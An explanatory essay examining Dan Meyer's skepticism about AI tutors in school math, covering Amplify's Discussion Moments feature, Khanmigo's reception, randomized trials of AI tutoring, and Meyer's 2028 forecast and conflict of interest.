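Meyer also still teaches. According to his EdTechnical biography, he taught eighth graders in Oakland "yesterday". In a 2026 interview, he told Craig Barton, a British math educator who works at the education company Eedi, that regularly visiting classrooms and teaching lessons was "a fantastic inoculation" against the wilder beliefs about AI. Barton wrote up the conversation in Eedi's *AI in Education #6*.

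### Discussion Moments

At Amplify, Meyer led the development of the company's first AI feature for classrooms. It addresses a problem that Desmos had helped create. When an activity has students explain themselves in writing, the teacher has far too much to read during the lesson. In *"Discussion Moments" Is Our AI Battery for the Social Classroom*, Meyer gives the example of a class of 25 students who wrote 300 words in response to one question, with no two answers alike.

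The question came from a grade 7 lesson on positive and negative numbers. Students move a submarine up and down a number line by adding floats, which raise it by one each, and anchors, which lower it by one each. Removing an anchor therefore raises the submarine, which gives students a way to picture subtracting a negative number. In one problem that EdReports describes, the submarine is at 3 and two imaginary students disagree about 3 − (−2). Marc thinks it means adding two anchors and ending up at 1, while Naoki correctly thinks it means removing two anchors and ending up at 5.

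Later in the lesson, the submarine is at 0 and a star is at +5. Students type a combination of floats and anchors that would reach the star, and try to think of one that nobody else will. One student wanted to add 1,000 floats and then 995 anchors.

While the answers come in, a message on the teacher's screen announces that the software is analysing them. A language model then picks out four, following instructions to find three that reach the star in different ways and one that might not. The teacher clicks on the message and gets a slide to show the class. With the student's 1,000 floats and three invented answers, it might contain these:

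| Student's answer | Calculation | Where the submarine ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 floats | 0 + 5 | 5 |
| Add 1,000 floats and 995 anchors | 0 + 1,000 − 995 | 5 |
| Remove 5 anchors | 0 − (−5) | 5 |
| Add 2 floats and 3 anchors | 0 + 2 − 3 | −1 |

The question "Which one is not like the others?" appears beside the answers. The last answer misses the star, perhaps because the student added 2 and 3 and forgot that anchors pull the submarine down. A student could also choose the third, since it is the only one that takes something away, or the second, because of its enormous numbers. Like the ski slope in Meyer's TED talk, the slide gives the class something to argue about. The teacher also gets a short script for starting the discussion.

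People made most of the decisions in advance. Meyer and three curriculum specialists looked for patterns in thousands of student answers to each problem, then decided whether the problem deserved a discussion and what kind. They then wrote separate AI instructions for each problem. In another format, the AI looks for a common wrong answer, and the class has to find something valuable in it before correcting it.

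Barton asked why the AI shouldn't leave the teacher out and show each student the four answers directly, with follow-up questions. Meyer replied that students don't care about bringing their best work to a chatbot, but do care what their classmates see. They also care when a teacher calls an answer wrong but very interesting. He argued that a teacher can only help with the thinking students are willing to offer, and that this attention from classmates and teachers makes them willing to offer more. Barton objected that some students in an Eedi study were more willing to ask an AI for help because it was less embarrassing. Meyer granted that this might matter in a toxic classroom, but he didn't think most students were in one.

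If seeing their work on the screen means as much to students as Meyer thinks, it matters whose work the AI chooses. A reader of his post asked whether the system tracks which students it has already featured. If the AI selects a certain style of writing even slightly more often, it could leave out the same children lesson after lesson, and a busy teacher might not notice.

Neither Meyer nor Amplify appears to have published any results. Meyer reported a small pilot followed by a larger one, with a couple of hundred teachers in all, and said the feature would be in Amplify Desmos Math the next school year. He wrote that it had "moved the needle" more than anything else he had tried in ten years of helping teachers lead discussions, including training, lesson notes and emails. He gave no figures, and his only evidence was that he had never found it so easy to recruit teachers for a project.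 The New York study offers some indirect support. Students there reported more understanding and enjoyment when their teachers used the software to select, order and display student work, but those teachers chose the work without AI.

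## What does he argue on Mathworlds, and how have his claims about AI tutors held up?

Meyer wrote about Discussion Moments in Mathworlds, his free newsletter on math teaching and the technology that companies sell to schools. He started it around 2020. Russo, in *How to immunize schools from bad tech*, calls dy/dan Meyer's "pre-2021 blog". Reletter's directory entry, *Mathworlds*, lists the newsletter as six years old, with 179 issues.

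For years Meyer sent out Mathworlds every Wednesday, writing about whatever had interested him most that week. In 2025 he stopped for eight months to draft a manuscript and build new technology for teaching math. He returned in December with *Why Teaching is Harder When the Math is Easier*, in which he promised more news of both projects soon. From then on he would write only when something interested him about both math education and educational technology, even if that meant months between issues.

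That issue describes a lesson that had humbled him the day before, when he was teaching an Oakland class to find the slope of a line from two points. The procedure is easy: for (1, 2) and (4, 8), subtract to get a rise of 6 and a run of 3, then divide to get 2. But he wanted students to know what the 2 meant, so he went from desk to desk asking whether one point was left or right of another, or how far he had to climb between them. He didn't know how to do that with 30 students, and he asked readers for ideas. Companies offer AI tutors as the answer to this shortage of attention. Meyer objects that a computer will readily encourage students to "subtract, subtract, and divide".

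He also writes about lessons that need no computer. For *Curriculum Has a Current* (2026), he watched three sixth-grade teachers teach the same lesson from Amplify Desmos Math. Each student got a number card, found classmates whose numbers were greater or had the opposite sign, and then lined up with the class from least to greatest. The designers had picked numbers that bring out common mistakes, such as thinking 9.45 is greater than 9.6 because it has more digits.

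Meyer thought this worked better than a worksheet with the same numbers, because sooner or later a classmate will disagree with you. He admits that he only imagined the comparison, so his argument for the lesson is untested. In one classroom, a student said that when a number gets bigger but has a negative sign, it is actually smaller. The idea is right (−9 is less than −6) but the wording is loose, and the teacher kept the discussion on it. Meyer advises new teachers to do the same by asking the student to repeat the idea, then asking a second student to restate it, "even if just to buy yourself time to think".

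### Why he expected chatbot tutors to disappoint

In June 2023, Natasha Singer of the New York Times wrote about schools in Newark, New Jersey, that were trying out Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI chatbot tutor. One class had to work out what fraction of the letters in MATHEMATICIAN are consonants. When students typed in the question, Khanmigo immediately gave them the correct answer, 7/13, though they were supposed to think about the question themselves. Later it gave Singer a wrong answer, 8/13.

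Meyer discussed both failures in *It's Pretty Clear That These Math Students Aren't Interested in Learning From …*. Khan Academy said its engineers had stopped Khanmigo from giving away this particular answer, but Meyer doubted they could patch every question in school math. Better models and better instructions can fix such mistakes, though, and Meyer himself still had some faith that models would stop making things up.

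His main objection rests on his belief that students want recognition from people, not software, so it would apply even to a chatbot that never made a mistake. Discussion Moments rests on the same belief. He meant to describe what students like, not to judge Khanmigo's quality. His evidence at the time was thin. He pointed out that Singer had not quoted any students praising the chatbot, and she replied that she had just written another article focused on students.

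A tutor also has to know when to step in. Meyer told Eedi's Craig Barton that this depends on what happened in yesterday's lesson, what is going on at home and how the student responds to pressure. Khan Academy struggled with a much simpler version of the problem. At first, students had to click on Khanmigo to get help. Later it offered help when they clicked into the answer box and out again, and by 2026 it was always on.

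Meyer tutored in the same eighth-grade class every Monday of the 2025–26 school year, usually with a group of boys who spoke Spanish better than he did. With four weeks left, the boy who "kind of runs the group" finally asked what to call him if he wanted help. Meyer told the story as a reason to doubt that AI could do the job. It is also a reason not to expect quick results from human tutors, since Meyer, a certified teacher with a doctorate in math education, needed most of a year to win the boys' trust.

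In autumn 2023, Meyer and Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, spoke to a group of education funders. Meyer published his remarks as *Chatbots Have a Math Problem and a People Problem*. He argued that children explain new ideas with gestures, sketches and half-finished sentences, but to use a chatbot they have to turn these into text and then translate the formal reply back. In Function Carnival, they can trace the cannon man's path in the air before they graph it. Better technology is more likely to resolve this objection than his others. OpenAI had just let ChatGPT users speak and upload images, and Meyer had already listed the ability to take in such input among the things a chatbot would need before it could transform a classroom.

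Even a chatbot that could read a student's sketch would see only that student's work. If every student is talking to a different chatbot about a different area of math, the teacher can't stop the class, show two interesting graphs and ask what is good about each. Meyer cited a RAND study of schools that used personalised learning, where students made modest gains in math and no significant gains in reading, and felt less of a sense of belonging. The study is a reasonable warning about AI tutors but not direct evidence against them, because it predates chatbots like Khanmigo and a school could keep some lessons for discussion and others for software.

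Meyer also doubts that the benefits reach most students. Research on practice software shows a pattern in which the best results come from the small minority who use it as intended, which Laurence Holt named "the 5 percent problem". Meyer's example, in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors* (2026), is a 2022 Khan Academy study that reported a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. That figure left out 95 percent of the students, and the remaining 5 percent may have been keen students who would have improved anyway. When Khan Academy later included many more of the students, Meyer wrote, the effect shrank to almost nothing.

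### "A non-event"

When Khan introduced Khanmigo in 2023, he predicted "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen". In April 2026 he told the education news site Chalkbeat that for many students it had been "a non-event" (reprinted in the Miami Herald as *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*). He compared Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a class and waits for students to ask for help, which some will do but most won't. His chief learning officer, Kristen DiCerbo, said that students "aren't great at asking questions well".

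Meyer responded within days with his obituary for Khanmigo. He found it odd to fault children for their questions, and thought it more likely that chatbots are bad at inviting and understanding those questions. Khan Academy had not abandoned Khanmigo, however, and was building it into its practice exercises. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan later explained that he had been talking about a new medium added to an existing platform, and insisted that the platform itself works.

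*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), which appeared in August, provides a better test than either man's opinion. It reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school. Students in those grades who were behind in math spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away and set up to give hints and questions instead of answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which often included other practice software.

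The Khan Academy students gained about 0.06 standard deviations more over a school year, and about 0.08 in the second year. Oreopoulos and Low estimated a gain of 0.14 for a student who took part for the whole second year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan chose to "anchor on" that last figure. The smaller figures include students however little they practised, so they avoid the 5 percent problem. They suggest that practice software can help ordinary struggling students a little if the school sets aside time for it, which is a better result than you would expect from Holt's argument.

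But the students hardly used the AI. Although 96 per cent messaged Khanmigo at least once, the median student did so on only a third of practice days, and in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most messages were answers of a word or two, or clicks on suggested prompts. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reported that many students tried to get the answer from Khanmigo and largely gave up when it refused. Khan Academy's fix for the problem that Meyer noticed in Newark had removed what many students wanted.

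Barshay wrote that the tutor "didn't add anything", which is a little stronger than the trial can support, because no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low instead compared their students' gains per hour with earlier estimates for Khan Academy alone and found them similar. They acknowledged that the tutor may have helped when students engaged with it.

Meyer was right that most students wouldn't want to talk to Khanmigo, but the trial doesn't show that he was right about why. Oreopoulos and Low suggest more ordinary reasons, such as habit, avoiding help and putting off effort. In his December 2025 issue, Meyer pointed to a RAND survey in which teachers recommended Khanmigo more than any other tool, but students used ordinary ChatGPT anyway. Students are evidently willing to type to a machine that does the work for them, which fits a wish to finish sooner at least as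 well as a wish for recognition from people.

A Stanford study described by LA School Report also found low use of another AI tutoring program. Students were supposed to use it for two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default in January 2026, during the trial, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it. A more forceful design may work better. Chalkbeat reported on a smaller experiment in the same district in which the chatbot appeared without being asked and students couldn't move on until they had answered correctly. They worked more slowly but more accurately, and did slightly better a week later without the AI, though the estimate was too imprecise to be sure of a difference. Khan Academy has since changed Khanmigo to offer help after a wrong answer,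 and the Tennessee trial can't show how well that version works.

### Trials where AI tutors did well

The best evidence against Meyer comes from trials in which students did use the AI, several of which Oreopoulos and Low summarise. In a trial at Harvard, Kestin and colleagues gave undergraduates two physics lessons in random order, one in a well-designed active-learning class and the other with an AI tutor built for the course. On a test straight afterwards, students gained roughly twice as much from the AI lesson as from the class.

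Meyer's general objection to results like this, as he told Hess, is that the comparison group often gets nothing, while the AI group also gets something extra, such as more time, tutoring or "extra-rich parents". That objection doesn't apply to the Harvard trial, which compared the AI tutor with a good class of the sociable kind he favours. A better objection is that the trial covered only two lessons, taken by Harvard students who were tested immediately. It shows that a carefully built AI tutor can teach motivated adults very well for a single lesson, but not whether a 13-year-old who is behind in math would still be using it months into the school year. In a newer study, reported by Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*, an AI assistant made college students less engaged and lowered their grades.

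Eedi ran a trial with Google in five British secondary schools. Students practised math on Eedi's platform, and when an answer revealed a misconception, a chat with a tutor opened. In randomly chosen sessions, a human tutor wrote the messages. In the rest, Google's model drafted them and an expert tutor checked each one before sending it. Students did at least as well with the AI's drafts as with the human tutor's messages.

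This weakens Meyer's claim that tutoring takes a sensitivity that software lacks, at least when it comes to choosing what to write. But the platform decided when the conversation started, and a person could correct every message. Eedi also presented the tutor to students as human. If students try harder for a person, as Meyer believes, these students had that reason to try in both kinds of session. The trial therefore can't show whether they would have tried as hard for a tutor they knew was a machine.

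A trial in Ghana is harder for him to explain. Across eleven schools, Henkel and colleagues tested Rori, a chatbot that tutors students in math over WhatsApp, in two sessions a week during school. Students gained about 0.36 standard deviations, slightly more than the average for human tutoring. Meyer might fairly answer that a chatbot has less to add in American classrooms, which already have plenty of practice software, but his claim about what students want can't hold everywhere.

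Meyer told Barton that AI may make the best teachers much better and the least experienced slightly worse, because a novice might not notice a nonsensical word problem. In a trial by Wang and colleagues, human tutors received suggestions from a language model as they worked. The share of topics their students mastered was 4 percentage points higher, and the least experienced tutors improved most. The result counts against Meyer's guess about novices, though it supports his preference for AI that helps a person teach.

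### The bet

In June 2023, Meyer bet that AI would bring, at most, "some limited quality of life improvements" for school math students and teachers. That autumn he set a five-year term for the forecast, ending in 2028. He repeated it in 2024 in *The Math Kids Most Want to Learn*, comparing AI in education to the modest conveniences Apple had just announced for its devices.

Surveys of teachers broadly support him, though the results depend heavily on the question. Hess cited an Education Week survey in which 3 per cent of teachers used AI "a lot", and Meyer replied that it had been 2 per cent a year earlier. In a recent Mathworlds issue listed on Reletter, he cited a Gallup survey in which 59 per cent of educators had used AI at all during the school year. A poll from March 2023 had already found 10 per cent using it daily. A teacher who asks a chatbot for one worksheet in September counts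 as a user in Gallup's survey but almost certainly isn't among Education Week's 3 per cent. Meyer hears of teachers using AI for emails to parents, recommendation letters and ideas for unfamiliar topics, which are the sort of small improvement he predicted.

So far his forecast looks much better than Khan's. It was also easy to win, because he never said how large an improvement would prove him wrong. Two years remain, and the Khanmigo that students used in Tennessee was a text chat first released in 2023.

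Meyer's forecast also left out harm. In 2023 he told the funders that pessimists could relax, because teachers would rethink their assignments and "it will be fine". Bastani and colleagues found that high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on exams taken without it. A version restricted to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. By 2026, Meyer was telling Russo that children were using tools that were "cognitively de-skilling them", and he welcomed parents' backlash against classroom technology as a late immune response. If his bet fails, it may be because he underestimated the harm AI would do.

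### What he would pay for instead

On 8 December 2025, Meyer argued against the motion "Maximizing School Improvement by 2035 Means Integrating AI into Classrooms Today" in a debate at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. His partner was Jake Tawney, a leader in a network of classical schools. Alex Kotran, who founded an AI education nonprofit, and Shanika Hope of Google argued for the motion.

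He told Hess afterwards that time and money schools spend on AI can't go to things with better evidence behind them, such as tutoring. Many tutoring programs fail, he said, but in the ones that work, a trusted adult from the community meets students in person several times a week and helps with work that matches their curriculum. Talking to Barton, he added higher teacher pay, smaller classes and support for families to the list of alternatives. Barton objected that some British students see two or three different math teachers in a week, and that AI should be compared with that, not with an ideal teacher. Meyer agreed that the problem was real, but thought people were ruling out the proven remedies because they cost money.

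In *Pivoting Edtech Towards Humanity* (2026), he offered the work of Saga, a tutoring organisation, in Chicago as an alternative to Khanmigo. Someone had told him that this work was difficult to do at scale. Meyer called that a strange standard, arguing that good things are often difficult and expensive while useless things are easy and cheap. He portrayed the person as grieving for Khanmigo.

The man then complained in the comments that Meyer had completely misinterpreted him. He said he didn't use chatbots, was deeply skeptical of AI in classrooms, and had just disliked seeing people gloat. He still argued that a district has to recruit and train tutors every year, and that if this is very hard, it counts against the plan.

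Meyer was right that scale matters. Oreopoulos and Low put the average effect of tutoring at about 0.3 standard deviations, but intensive programs often cost several thousand dollars per student per year and have persistent trouble finding staff. The Khan Academy program produced a gain of at least 0.06 standard deviations for about $15 per student, in sessions the district was already running. If tutoring costs $3,000, it produces about five times the gain for 200 times the price. The $15 cost also undercuts Meyer's complaint in 2023 that Khanmigo was too expensive, when Newark faced a fee of $60 per student on top of the $10 it already paid Khan Academy. But a district can't match the effect of a tutor by buying Khan Academy five times, so Meyer's expensive option, tutoring, may be the only one with a large enough effect for students who are far behind.

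Meyer's employer also has a stake in the argument. "I have a conflict of interest here," he told Hess, before describing AI-generated lessons as sloppy and a great advertisement for Amplify's. The conflict extends to chatbot tutors, because Amplify and Khan Academy both sell to school districts and Amplify's lessons depend on teachers leading discussions. Independent researchers and Khan himself agree with Meyer about how little students used Khanmigo. Readers have more reason for caution when he promotes Discussion Moments without the kind of controlled comparison he expects from makers of AI tutors.
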